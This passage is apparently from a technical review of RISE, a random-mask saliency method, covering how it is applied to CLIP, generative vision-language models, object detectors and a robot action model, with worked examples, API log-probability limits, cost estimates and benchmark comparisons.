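Some of RISE's advantage over Grad-CAM may come from its finer grid. On a 64 by 64 image, Swin-Tiny's last stage is only a 2 by 2 grid, so Grad-CAM can distinguish little more than four areas, while RISE used an 8 by 8 grid. The result therefore does not show that Grad-CAM failed because it is a white-box method.

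The study then repeated the audit on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects and materials. The networks classified each item as good or defective. The table gives averages for 200 defective items, with each network trained once. Overlap measures how well the map matches a person's outline of the defect, and higher is better. In each pair, the first number is for Grad-CAM (Attention Rollout for ViT-Tiny) and the second is for RISE.

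| Network | Deletion | Insertion | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.413 / 0.886 | 0.846 / 0.905 | 0.133 / 0.165 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 / 0.938 | 0.944 / 0.937 | 0.141 / 0.206 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 / 0.709 | 0.909 / 0.927 | 0.102 / 0.162 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 / 0.656 | 0.855 / 0.792 | 0.244 / 0.116 |

RISE scored worse than Grad-CAM on the deletion test for all three networks that used it, even though RISE and the test both hid pixels by setting them to zero. This is better evidence than the flamingo example that the test does not automatically favour RISE.

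The three measures also conflict on which method is better. On every network, the method with the better deletion score had the worse overlap with the defect. Only on DenseNet121 did the same method have both the better deletion score and the better insertion score.

RISE could not serve as a control here, because its own scores ranged from 0.656 to 0.938. The study suggests that the networks' earlier training on ImageNet had given them very different internal features. Finer grids, of 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 cells, brought no consistent improvement, but the study tested them on only 50 images. It also kept the number of masks at 4,000, though a grid with 1,024 cells needs many more masks than one with 64.

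Another possible cause is that a network trained to spot damage treats black patches as damage. A deletion score of 0.938 means the predicted class had an average probability of 0.938 while the picture gradually disappeared. If nearly every masked image also scores high for "defective", the scores differ little between masks and the map is mostly count noise, as may have happened with the goldfish photograph. Subtracting the mean from the scores of the same 4,000 masks would show how much of the failure came from that noise, but the study did not do this.

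## Why has RISE been proposed for vision-language models?

The main reasons for using RISE on vision-language models apply equally to other black-box methods. Companies keep many of the strongest models closed, one procedure can work with every architecture, attention and gradient maps are hard to trust in these models, and forward passes need less memory than backward passes. Each reason has some merit, but few researchers have proposed RISE by name.

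### Who has proposed it

The oldest and clearest proposal comes from the captioning test described above, where Petsiuk and colleagues used the probability of the next word as the target score. LLaVA also computes this kind of probability, so RISE can use it in the same way.

*Black-Box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2021) extended RISE to models that draw boxes around objects. In the new version, D-RISE, the target score measures how closely a detection in the masked image matches the original one in both position and category. The paper recommends D-RISE because it needs only a detector's inputs and outputs, but the paper is about object detection, not answering questions about images.

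*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) makes the most direct statement about commercial models, saying that researchers have adapted "gradient-free approaches like D-RISE" to them. This is weak evidence that anyone has done so, because the source it cites is the D-RISE paper itself, which is older than those models. The PixelSHAP paper's other example of a gradient-free approach is Meaningful Perturbation (2017), which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes as optimising a mask. The method's inventors used gradients to do this.

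Software developers have also run a version of RISE on part of CLIP. XAITK's *MC-RISE Tutorial*, written for a saliency-map toolkit, applies the multi-colour version described above to a classifier based on CLIP's vision transformer. The classifier has 43 fixed outputs, and the tutorial explains only the "Stop sign" output. The tutorial shows that the code runs on such a network, but it doesn't test how images and text interact.

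Other papers use RISE as a baseline that a new method should outperform. Chen (2022), in *gScoreCAM*, ran it on CLIP and used one of its maps, which covered two suitcases and the printed word "baggage", as an example of a noisy result. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, compared RISE with their own methods on CLIP and ResNet-101, but left it out of their experiments on LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL. Although they argue strongly for black-box methods, they rate random-mask methods such as RISE as only moderately faithful.

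### Access to closed models

Gu and colleagues write that many high-performing multimodal models let users obtain outputs but not gradients, which makes perturbation more realistic than gradient-based methods. This argument applies to models available only through an API, not to CLIP, LLaVA or the Qwen-VL models discussed above, whose weights anyone can download. For API-only models, a RISE map depends on what the API returns.

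OpenAI's API reference lists token log-probabilities as an optional part of a response, but its description of the option doesn't mention images. Posts on the company's developer forum suggest that support varies with the model and settings. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting log-probabilities from both models, but says the list was empty after switching on structured outputs, which force the reply into a fixed format. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reports that asking for 20 alternatives per token worked on GPT-5.4 but not on GPT-5.4-mini.

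The developer who tested GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also turned reasoning off, because the API doesn't support log-probabilities for reasoning output. A map made that way explains the answer the model gives without reasoning. The model may rely on other parts of the image when it reasons first.

Google introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Support has since become inconsistent. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt, a user of Google's forum, reports receiving none from either model, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer describes an error on two Gemini 3 previews that had worked until that day, and a later post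 says that 2.5 had stopped working too. According to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a newer Google interface omits the settings for requesting log-probabilities.

These reports come from individual users, and either company can change its service at any time, so it is worth checking whether a request with an image returns the numbers before planning a map.

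Even when the option works, the API returns only the token the model chose and a few of the most probable alternatives, which is only part of what RISE needs. If the target is "yes" and it is missing from a list of 20 tokens, its probability is at most 1/21, or about 5%, because 20 other tokens are at least as probable, so counting it as zero does little harm. With a list of five, the limit rises to 1/6, or about 17%. A missing token is a bigger problem when using log-probabilities, since its log-probability could be −3 or −20.

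Longer answers are harder to score because, if a masked image leads the model to start with a different word, the response contains no probabilities for the rest of the original answer. The caller would need an API that can score a supplied text, or at least continue from one.

### When only text comes back

If the API doesn't return probabilities, the caller can still ask the question about each masked image and check whether the reply matches the original answer. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If the API samples its replies from the model's probabilities, each score equals, on average, the probability of the original answer for that masked image, so RISE still estimates the same map but needs more masks.

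In the toy image, comparing the two grass cells with a standard error of 0.005 takes 7,200 masks when the model's target score is available and 19,200 when the model returns only a sampled reply. Both counts assume that the mean is subtracted first. The target score has a variance of 0.09 over the random masks, while a sampled reply, scored as 1 or 0 with the same mean of 0.4, has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

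With a fixed number of requests, the best way to reduce this noise is to ask for one reply per mask, because each new mask provides information about the image as well as another sampled reply. Asking for ten replies per mask would lower the number of masks to 8,400 but raise the number of requests to 84,000.

The penalty is much larger when the answer's probability barely changes between masks. Suppose it is 0.97 for half the masks and 0.99 for the other half. The variance of the probability is 0.0001 and the variance of a sampled match is 0.0196, so the text-only version needs 196 times as many masks.

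Some APIs can be set to return the most probable reply every time. This removes the sampling noise, but the score then depends only on whether the answer changed. If the toy model answers "cow" whenever the probability of that answer is above 0.5, it does so only when both halves are visible. The cow still ranks above the grass, but the rise from 0.1 to 0.3 when one half appears no longer affects the score. If no mask changes the answer, the correct map is flat, even if the masks changed the model's confidence a lot.

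### One procedure for every architecture

The same RISE code can explain any model that accepts an image and returns a score. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues make this argument for their own black-box method in *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models*. Their method estimates Shapley values for a 12 by 12 grid of image patches. Occlusion and LIME have the same advantage, so Nishankar and colleagues group both with RISE.

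White-box methods need more adaptation. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) adapted IGOS++, which uses gradients to find a mask marking regions that lower the target score when hidden and raise it when shown alone. Some vision-language models cut a large image into crops before encoding it, and the usual cropping code blocks gradients, so Xing and colleagues had to rewrite that step to let gradients through. Other models send the image through several encoders, so they applied one mask to the image before any encoder received it.

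RISE also masks the image first, so it could have worked without changes to the cropping code. But the adapted IGOS++ worked on LLaVA-1.5, on LLaVA-OneVision, which uses crops, and on Cambrian, which has several encoders. For open models, therefore, RISE saves programming time. Methods that trace information through a transformer's layers may still face a larger obstacle, since Xing and colleagues describe them as hard to apply to these designs.

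Two models' maps are not directly comparable even when they are made with the same procedure, because models depend on the image to different degrees. Xing and colleagues blurred whole images from MMVP, a set of 300 questions about images that CLIP has trouble telling apart, and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. It fell by less than 30% for 25.3% of LLaVA-1.5's answers but only 3.3% of Cambrian's.

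If a model gives the same answer when the image is completely blurred, that answer comes largely from the question and the language model's priors. Its RISE map would have a high minimum value and little contrast. A colour overlay can hide this, so anyone comparing models needs the range of values in each map as well as its picture.

### Doubts about attention, similarity and gradient maps

Shen (2025) argues in *GLIMPSE* that attention maps cover only part of the model's computation and have no strong causal relationship to the output. Attention Rollout also amplifies noise in deep networks.

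Similarity maps compare the vector for each image patch with the vector for a word and highlight the closest matches. ColPali, a model that searches for document pages, provides such maps. In *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, Zimmermann and Boussard (2025) analysed them theoretically and experimentally and found them "fragile and often misleading". According to Chen, maps based on the similarity of CLIP's image and text tokens work well only if the picture has a single object. A close match between two vectors also does not show that the output would change if the patch were removed.

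Zimmermann and Boussard propose tracing how the model accumulates evidence from individual patches, which relies even more on the model's internals. Their study is therefore a reason to distrust similarity maps, but not to prefer black-box methods such as RISE.

Gradients may be a poor way to explain a model's answer because they describe very small changes, while people usually want to know what would happen if part of the image were missing. Gu and colleagues add that an answer depends on how visual tokens interact with the language context, so gradients through the vision encoder are unreliable proxies for causal influence. Shen argues that gradients fluctuate strongly from layer to layer, which produces speckled maps, and considers the problem worse in the deep networks of current models.

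Shen nevertheless builds a white-box method, GLIMPSE, from these two signals. It multiplies each layer's attention weights by their positive gradients, so a connection counts only if the model attends to it and strengthening it would raise the score of the token being explained. GLIMPSE then combines the layers, giving more weight to later ones and to those with larger gradients. Finally, it merges the maps for all the answer's tokens, giving more weight to tokens the model predicted confidently and to those closely tied to the question. Shen calls the method model-agnostic, meaning that it works with any model that generates text token by token, but it needs access to the attention weights and gradients.

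Shen objects to perturbation mainly because it takes too much computation. GLIMPSE needs one forward pass plus one backward pass for each generated token, so a 60-token answer takes 61 passes, compared with 8,000 for a RISE map at the original ResNet50 setting. This is a strong argument for GLIMPSE on open models. Shen also says that perturbation methods need more forward passes as the sequence gets longer. This is less convincing for RISE, because Xing and colleagues score a complete answer in one forward pass by supplying it together with the question. A longer answer makes each RISE pass slower, but it doesn't by itself require more masks.

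Shen reports that GLIMPSE is more faithful than earlier methods and improves the rank correlation with human attention by over 46%. This correlation measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and Xing and colleagues consider human attention "not very relevant for analyzing models".

RISE avoids these particular doubts by changing the image and recording the model's output. But it has the problem of unfamiliar inputs, described above for classifiers.

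### Memory

RISE can use less memory than gradient-based methods because it runs only forward passes. A backward pass needs many of the activations from the forward pass, so a program normally stores them until then. Without a backward pass, the program can discard them as it goes. This matters to people who run a model on their own hardware, who are rarely the ones who lack access to its internals.

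Gu and colleagues measured peak memory, in gigabytes, on 100 questions from RePOPE, a test of whether models report objects that are not in the picture. They compared two white-box methods, IGOS++ and LLaVA-CAM, with their own forward-only methods, CoPAIR and TRACE, which search for a small set of regions that preserves the target answer.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | With memory-saving settings | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | With memory-saving settings |
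|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGOS++ | 93.9 | 18.9 | 35.2 | 18.4 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 37.1 | 16.3 | 27.1 | 16.0 |
| CoPAIR and TRACE | 13.4 | – | 7.2 | – |

The forward-only memory figure for LLaVA is close to the minimum needed to run the model, because storing about seven billion parameters at two bytes each already takes 13 or 14 GB.

The memory-saving settings weaken the argument considerably. They include gradient checkpointing, which discards most activations and recomputes them during the backward pass, a more memory-efficient way to compute attention, and a cap on image size. On LLaVA, they reduce the memory gap between IGOS++ and the forward-only methods from 80.5 GB to 5.5 GB. All the methods then fit on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 GB. The remaining gap could still determine which methods fit with a larger model or a card with less memory.

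These measurements support forward-only methods in general. Gu and colleagues did not run RISE on either model, but it would use the same kind of forward pass. Its peak memory use should therefore be similar if it scores one masked image at a time, as they did. Scoring masks in batches of 32, as Facebook's code does, would be faster but lose some of the memory savings.

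## How is RISE run on a vision-language model, and what does it cost?

RISE uses the same masks and weighted sum on a vision-language model as on a classifier, but the target score is different. The user has to choose it, and that choice determines what the map explains. RISE needs one forward pass per mask. At the speeds and prices assumed below, running the original 8,000 masks could take seconds on CLIP or about half an hour on a model that writes text, and could cost 16 dollars on a model behind an API.

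### Matching an image with a text

For CLIP, the simplest target score is the raw cosine similarity between the masked image and one text. This shows which parts of the picture match the text. The alternative is the probability that a softmax over several texts gives to that one, which shows why it scores higher than the others.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a beach and the text is "a dog on a beach". Showing the dog raises the similarity by 0.05, and showing the sand raises it by 0.04. The rival text "a cat on a beach" gains 0.02 from the dog and 0.04 from the sand. The rival "a dog in a park" gains 0.05 from the dog and 0.01 from the sand. OpenAI's released CLIP models multiply similarities by 100 before the softmax, so a lead of 0.03 becomes 3 and gives a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a tie. These are the effects of showing each part:

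| Target score | Dog | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "a dog on a beach" | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Probability against "a cat on a beach" | +0.45 | 0 |
| Probability against "a dog in a park" | 0 | +0.45 |

All three maps would be correct, so a softmax map needs its list of rival texts printed next to it.

The better score is usually the one that the system's decision depends on. Lu and Ebrahimi (2023) faced the same choice in *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*. Their face recognition system accepts two photographs as a match if their similarity passes a threshold, without considering any other face, so they used the raw similarity as the mask weight and explained each pair separately. Their method, S-RISE, masks one photograph at a time and leaves the other complete. Raw similarity also suits an image search with a similarity cut-off. A classifier built from CLIP picks the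 best of several texts, so a score that compares those texts suits it better.

Softmax probabilities can hide real changes when one text has a much higher similarity to the image than the other. A lead of 0.10 in similarity gives a probability of 0.99995, and a mask that cuts the lead to 0.06 only lowers the probability to 0.9975. The difference between the two similarities does not saturate in this way. RISE only multiplies scores by masks and adds them up, so the map of this difference is the difference between the two texts' maps, if both use the same masks, and needs no separate run.

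Running RISE on more texts for the same image adds almost no compute, because CLIP encodes images separately from text. A program can store the 8,000 image vectors and compare them with any number of texts later.

### Subtracting the mean from CLIP similarities

Subtracting the mean score before weighting the masks, as described above, matters a great deal when the scores are raw similarities. If, for illustration, the similarities average 0.25 over the masked images with a standard deviation of 0.03, subtracting the mean reduces the noise in ranking weak cells about as much as using 70 times as many masks would. The real mean and standard deviation depend on the model, the text and the masks.

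For example, a cell that raises the similarity by 0.01 when visible has a contrast of 0.005 at $p=0.5$. With 8,000 masks, the standard error of the gap between this cell and an irrelevant one is about 0.004 with the original formula, so the cell is barely distinguishable from noise. Subtracting the mean reduces the standard error to about 0.0005, which makes the cell obvious using the same forward passes.

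S-RISE uses a plain weighted sum of 1,000 masks without subtracting the mean. Lu and Ebrahimi rescale the maps afterwards, but this cannot remove the noise because it leaves the order of the pixels unchanged. Comparing two texts helps because the baseline that both similarities share cancels out, so the mean of the difference is much closer to zero.

### From one word to a whole answer

For models that write text, the basic score is the next-word probability that Petsiuk and colleagues used for captions. Scoring "A horse and carriage on a city street" one word at a time would take eight passes per masked image. A transformer can do it in one. When it reads a text, it computes the probabilities for the next token at every position, using only the image and the text up to that position. Xing and colleagues use this to score an existing answer by adding it to the prompt after the question. Applied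 to RISE, the procedure is:

1. Ask the question about the complete image and save the tokens of the answer.
2. Draw the masks and apply each one to the image.
3. For each masked image, run the model once on the image, the question and the saved answer.
4. At the position just before each answer token, read the log-probability of that token.
5. For each token, subtract its mean score over all masks and compute the weighted sum of the masks.

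One set of masks therefore gives a map for every token. The model writes nothing after step 1, so the answer stays the same for every masked image. The maps show what supports that answer, but not what the model would have written from a masked image.

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the map of the whole answer is the sum of the token maps. This does not work for ordinary probabilities, which multiply.

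### A worked example

Suppose a photograph shows a woman holding a red umbrella in a street. The user asks "What is the woman holding?" and the model answers "A red umbrella", which we treat as three tokens. The image has four cells, of which one shows the top of the umbrella, one shows the woman's hand on the handle, and two show the street. The probabilities below are invented, and masking the street cells never changes them.

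| Visible parts | "A" | "red" | "umbrella" | Log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top and hand | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.95 | −0.79 |
| Top only | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.84 |
| Hand only | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.4 | −4.14 |
| Neither | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −5.52 |

At $p=0.5$ the four combinations are equally likely, and the mean log-probability is −2.82. The answer averages −0.81 over the masks that show the top of the umbrella, so the contrast of that cell is −0.81 + 2.82 = 2.01. The same calculation for each token gives these contrasts:

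| Cell | "A" | "red" | "umbrella" | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of umbrella | 0 | 1.24 | 0.77 | 2.01 |
| Hand on handle | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Street (each cell) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The token maps contain information that the whole-answer map loses. The hand helps the model name the object but not its colour.

Using the answer's probability instead of its log-probability would make the hand look less important. Showing the hand raises the average probability by only 0.018, about 4% of the effect of showing the umbrella's top, compared with 18% on the log scale. Most of the hand's effect on the log scale comes from masks that hide the top, where showing the hand raises the answer's probability from 0.004 to 0.016. This fourfold rise is large on the log scale, even though the answer remains very unlikely. Probabilities are better for finding what makes the answer likely, while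 log-probabilities are better for long answers, whose probabilities are all close to zero.

### Words the model can guess without the image

The map for "A" is flat because the model gives "A" the same probability whichever parts of the image are visible. A flat map is correct for a word that the model predicts from the question and the grammar alone. Without the subtraction in step 5, count noise would make the map uneven.

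Xing and colleagues found many such tokens in LLaVA-1.5's answers. Asked who painted a picture, the model replied "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci." They compared each token's probability given the original image with its probability given a completely blurred one. The probabilities of words such as "was" and "by" barely changed. Those of the later pieces of the painter's name barely changed either, because once the model has read the start of "Leonardo", it can complete the name without the image. The evidence from the image would therefore appear in the map for the first piece of the name, and the map for "Vinci" could be flat even if the model used the image to identify the painter.

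To fix this, they compute how much each token's log-probability falls when the image is blurred, keep only the tokens whose fall exceeds a threshold, and use the sum of those tokens' log-probabilities as the target score. This takes one extra forward pass. They always leave out the first token, which often determines how the rest of the sentence is built. Applied literally, this rule would leave no tokens to score in a one-token answer such as "yes". For such answers, the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" is a reasonable score, and a single forward pass provides both.

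It may seem that subtracting the text-only score, meaning the score with the image completely hidden or blurred, would remove the influence of language from the map. But this score is a single number $b$ for the whole image, so

$$\mathbb{E}[f-b \mid M(\lambda)=1] = S(\lambda)-b.$$

Subtracting $b$ shifts every cell by the same amount, so the expected ranking stays the same. In the umbrella example, $b$ is −5.52, and subtracting it changes the RISE scores from −0.81, −2.46 and −2.82 to 4.71, 3.06 and 2.70. The new scores are easier to interpret because they measure how much a partly visible image adds to the text. But the subtraction cannot reveal visual evidence that the original map lacked.

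Subtracting the text-only score also doesn't replace subtracting the mean. In this example, the mean square of the scores is 12.2 originally, 11.6 after subtracting the text-only score, and 4.3 after subtracting the mean. The text-only score is far from the masked images' average score, so subtracting it removes little count noise.

### When the answer changes

The exact-match score described above for models that return only text treats "a man drinking water" and "a man drinks from a glass" as completely different. *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* (Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a graded score, which is the cosine between the vectors a text encoder produces for the two texts.

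The test used Shapley values rather than RISE, on the OFA model. For the question "What is the subject doing?" and the answer "drinking", the map highlighted the glass. The image was divided into only 11 or 12 regions, few enough to try every combination, which takes 2,048 runs for 11 regions.

The same score would work with RISE's masks, but the map would then depend on two models. If the text encoder gives "a red umbrella" and "a blue umbrella" nearly identical embeddings, the map will miss the evidence for the colour. Cafagna and colleagues chose whole-answer scores partly because separate maps for each token take a lot of computation. The fixed-answer procedure above avoids that extra computation by getting every token's score from the same pass. It is the better option where log-probabilities are available.

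### Boxes and robot actions

Some vision-language models, including Alibaba's Qwen-VL series, can answer "Where is the dog?" with the coordinates of a box. D-RISE, the version of RISE for object detectors, has a suitable kind of score. It compares the target box $d_t$ with each box $d_j$ that the detector proposes for the masked image, and keeps the best match:

$$f = \max_j \; \mathrm{IoU}(d_t,d_j)\cdot\cos(P_t,P_j)\cdot O_j.$$

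IoU (intersection over union) is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. $P$ is a list of class probabilities, and $O_j$ is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object. The score is the product of the IoU, the class similarity and the confidence, so a low value for any of them gives a low score. For example, values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 give a score of 0.50.

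D-RISE can also examine an object that the detector missed, because the target box does not have to come from the detector. *Black-Box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* reports that detectors often use evidence outside the box, such as the ski poles when detecting skis.

A model that generates coordinates as text usually gives no class probabilities or confidence for its boxes, so only the overlap would remain. Overlap still has an advantage over token probabilities, because moving a box by one pixel can change a token completely but barely changes the overlap. However, the model has to generate a new box for every masked image, which takes several steps instead of one pass.

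In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied RISE's masks to π0.5, a vision-language-action model that takes a written instruction and three camera views and predicts a robot arm's next action. Their target score is the squared difference between the actions predicted from the masked and complete views. A large difference means the mask hid something important, so they weight the hidden cells instead of the visible ones. They replaced hidden areas with a blurred copy and used a 7 by 7 grid, $p=0.3$ and only 100 masks.

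Their algorithm defines $p$ as the probability of keeping a cell, but the results table labels it the "masking ratio". The formula divides by $1-p$ for hidden cells, which fits the keep probability, so a typical mask hides about 70% of each view.

Ranking the cells by their expected scores does not require subtracting the mean, as Zhang and colleagues argue, but ranking them by scores estimated from 100 masks does. Each cell is hidden in 70 masks on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6, so its score would vary by about 6.5% even if every mask changed the action equally. Smoothing the enlarged masks would reduce this variation to about 4%, and subtracting the mean would remove it.

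Their tests also don't show that 100 masks are enough. They chose the setting with the smallest error in the robot's actions, and at $p=0.3$ that error rose from 0.0037 with 100 masks to 0.0053 with 200. More masks make a map less noisy, so an error that rises with more masks is not a good measure of the map's accuracy.

The maps still contained useful information. For each of 41 tasks, Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the map's top 10% fell on irrelevant background. Over five repeats, this share correlated at −0.77 with the robot's success rate. Averaging over many frames would reduce the noise of individual maps. Part of the correlation may come from the difference between familiar tasks, where the robot succeeded in 59% of attempts, and new ones, where it succeeded in 24%.

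They also altered the background and checked whether the map changed most when the action did. The two changes had correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 for their maps and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention maps. This test suits their method, which computes its maps from changes in the action.

Scoring by squared difference assumes there is one sensible action. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, hiding an irrelevant area might make it switch sides and produce a large score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. π0.5 also generates actions from random noise, so all runs should use the same noise. Otherwise, two predictions from the same image could differ, and the score would include that difference.

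### Hiding words as well as image cells

A saliency map covers only the image, but a vision-language model also takes text as input. A program can hide random words along with random image cells, then average the model's scores over the masks that leave each word visible. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) also estimates how much each pair of inputs contributes together, such as the word "dog" and the patch that shows the dog. Its method, FIxLIP, samples masks as RISE does, then fits a model with a term for every input and every pair.

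CLIP encodes images and texts separately, so this takes much less computation than it sounds. The program encodes 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked texts, then compares every image with every text. This gives a million similarities from 2,000 encodings. They are less informative than a million independent samples, because each masked image appears in 1,000 of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the variance of their estimated fitting error in this case is at best the same as with a million independent samples, and at worst the same as with about 500.

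The number of pairs limits the method. A version of CLIP with 196 image patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs, 5,880 of which join a patch to a token. Baniecki and colleagues therefore suggest estimating only these mixed pairs, or only the pairs among the 72 most important inputs.

RISE can answer a simpler version of the question with almost no extra computation, because it can reuse the stored image vectors. Subtracting the map for "a photo on a beach" from the map for "a photo of a dog on a beach" shows where adding the dog to the text changes the match. This difference shows the effect of the words in only one context.

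Hiding words raises a similar baseline problem. Baniecki and colleagues note that a caption becomes ambiguous when most of its tokens are missing, so they favour higher keep probabilities. Hiding tokens independently can also leave meaningless fragments of words. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies FIxLIP to a version of CLIP for biomedical images, where a long medical term may be split into several tokens.

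In a generative model, the image and the question pass through the same network, so a million combinations of image and text masks would take a million forward passes. A program can still draw one random text mask for each image mask, but removing "colour" from "What colour is the car?" changes the question, so the image map would average over several different questions.

### Forward passes, time and price

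The time for one map is the number of masks divided by the number of masked images the model can score per second. The API price is the number of masks times the tokens per query times the price per token. The table uses assumed speeds of 1,000 images per second for CLIP and five per second for a generative model on the user's own hardware. For the API, it uses an assumed price of $2 per million input tokens and 1,000 tokens per query.

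| Masks | CLIP | Generative model | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 20 seconds | $0.20 |
| 500 | 0.5 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds | $1 |
| 2,000 | 2 seconds | 6 minutes 40 seconds | $4 |
| 8,000 | 8 seconds | 26 minutes 40 seconds | $16 |

At 8,000 masks, mapping 100 images through the API would cost 1,600 dollars. Output tokens add little if the answer is one word, but the fixed-answer procedure may not be available. If the API gives log-probabilities only for tokens it generates, but can continue a supplied partial answer, each explained token needs its own query for each mask. Mapping all three tokens of "A red umbrella" would then cost about 48 dollars for one image.

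On an Nvidia V100, D-RISE took about 70 seconds for 5,000 masks with the detector YOLOv3 (about 71 images per second) and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN (about 29 per second). One run covered every detected object in the image. In the robot study, 100 masks took 5.18 seconds, or about 19 per second.

RISE is "embarrassingly parallel", as Sarpong and Commey put it, so eight graphics cards could make a map in roughly an eighth of the time, though the total computation would stay the same. Batching on a single card helps less if one image already uses most of the card's capacity. In the robot study, a single prediction took 0.079 seconds, so 100 in a row would take 7.9 seconds, and batching saved about a third of that.

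Innani and colleagues recommend reporting the number and size of the masks and how far they shift. For vision-language models, the exact prompt, the target score and the image resolution matter as well, because changing any of them can change the map.

### Caching and image tiles

Caching often saves little computation. A language model can reuse its stored computation for the start of a prompt, but only up to the first token that differs. Every mask changes the image, so in the many prompts that put the image before the question, the model has to process the question again for each mask. Putting the question first would allow some reuse, but if 50 of 1,000 tokens come before the image, at least 95% of the work remains. The new order may also change the model's answer.

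Caching is more useful for asking several questions about the same picture. The program can process one masked image, reuse the result for every question, and then move on to the next mask. Storing the results for all the masks would be impractical. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the cached values for an image's 576 tokens fill about 300 megabytes, so 8,000 masked images would need about 2.4 terabytes.

Many recent models cut a large image into tiles and often add a shrunken copy of the whole image. If only the tiles were masked, the hidden parts would still be visible in the copy. RISE therefore has to mask the original image, as it normally does, before the model's software cuts it up. The masked image should keep its original dimensions so that the software always cuts it into the same tiles.

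Splitting a picture into tiles also raises the price. If a picture needs four tiles and an overview, at 600 tokens each, a query has 3,000 image tokens and a map with 8,000 masks costs at least $48. Shrinking the picture first would reduce the price but could make small text unreadable, and then the map would explain the model's answer to a different input. Small details require a finer grid. On an image 2,100 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid is 300 pixels across, which may be wider than the line of text that the question is about.

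## How does RISE compare with other methods on vision-language models?

On CLIP, RISE gets much lower insertion scores than methods that search step by step for the best image regions, but higher scores than most other methods. Part of the search methods' lead comes from optimising almost the same quantity that insertion measures. There are few comparisons on models that write text, and the main results on two common tests, POPE and RePOPE, do not include RISE.

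### Results on CLIP

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, compared RISE with other methods on several models, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs that each model had classified correctly. They gave RISE 500 masks. Their own method, LIMA, is a greedy search over 49 superpixels. These are the results for CLIP with ViT-L, a large vision transformer, as its image encoder:

| Method | Forward passes | Seconds | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
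|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,660 | 8.8 | 0.744 | 0.093 | 0.652 |
| RISE | 500 | 2.0 | 0.535 | 0.162 | 0.373 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 1, plus 1 backward | 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.137 | 0.341 |
| HSIC attribution | 500 | 2.5 | 0.440 | 0.157 | 0.283 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1,000 | 4.3 | 0.359 | 0.281 | 0.078 |
| Plain gradient | 1, plus 1 backward | 0.1 | 0.194 | 0.304 | −0.110 |

The last column is a check against chance. Removing the first 30% of randomly ordered pixels leaves a random 70% visible, as does inserting the first 70%. Because both tests here use the same fill, a random order has the same insertion and deletion scores on average. Compared with random, RISE is far better, Kernel SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) is only slightly better with twice as many passes as RISE, and the plain gradient is worse.

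The difference also shows why a deletion score alone can mislead. On CLIP with a ResNet-101 encoder, the gradient method Integrated Gradients had a deletion score of 0.048, almost as good as LIMA's 0.045. But its insertion score was only 0.080, so its order of pixels was little better than random. Scattered black pixels probably disrupt the network quickly wherever they fall, which would explain the low deletion score.

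RISE and HSIC attribution used the same number of passes, so the comparison between them is fair. RISE had the better insertion score on both versions of CLIP, and HSIC attribution had a slightly better deletion score on both. Grad-ECLIP also beat RISE on deletion but not on insertion.

RISE doesn't always beat white-box methods on insertion. On ImageBind, which matches images with text much as CLIP does, Integrated Gradients scored 0.558 to RISE's 0.470 and also had the better deletion score.

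LIMA's lead over RISE is large, but LIMA used over three times as many passes. Each pass also took longer, because each step of LIMA's search depends on the previous one, while RISE can score all its masks in parallel. RISE could have scored about 2,150 masks in the time LIMA took on ViT-L. Chen and colleagues report a 61.8% improvement in insertion over Grad-ECLIP, although the scores in their table work out to 56%. The improvement over RISE is 39%.

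More masks would probably not close the gap. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports insertion scores on CLIP ViT-L/14 of 0.799 for its faster search, which took 872 passes, and 0.824 for ordinary greedy search, which took 1,736. RISE scored about 0.636, 16.26 points below PhaseWin. The paper lists 5,000 passes for RISE on another network, ResNet-101. If RISE used as many on CLIP, PhaseWin scored higher with less than a fifth of the passes.

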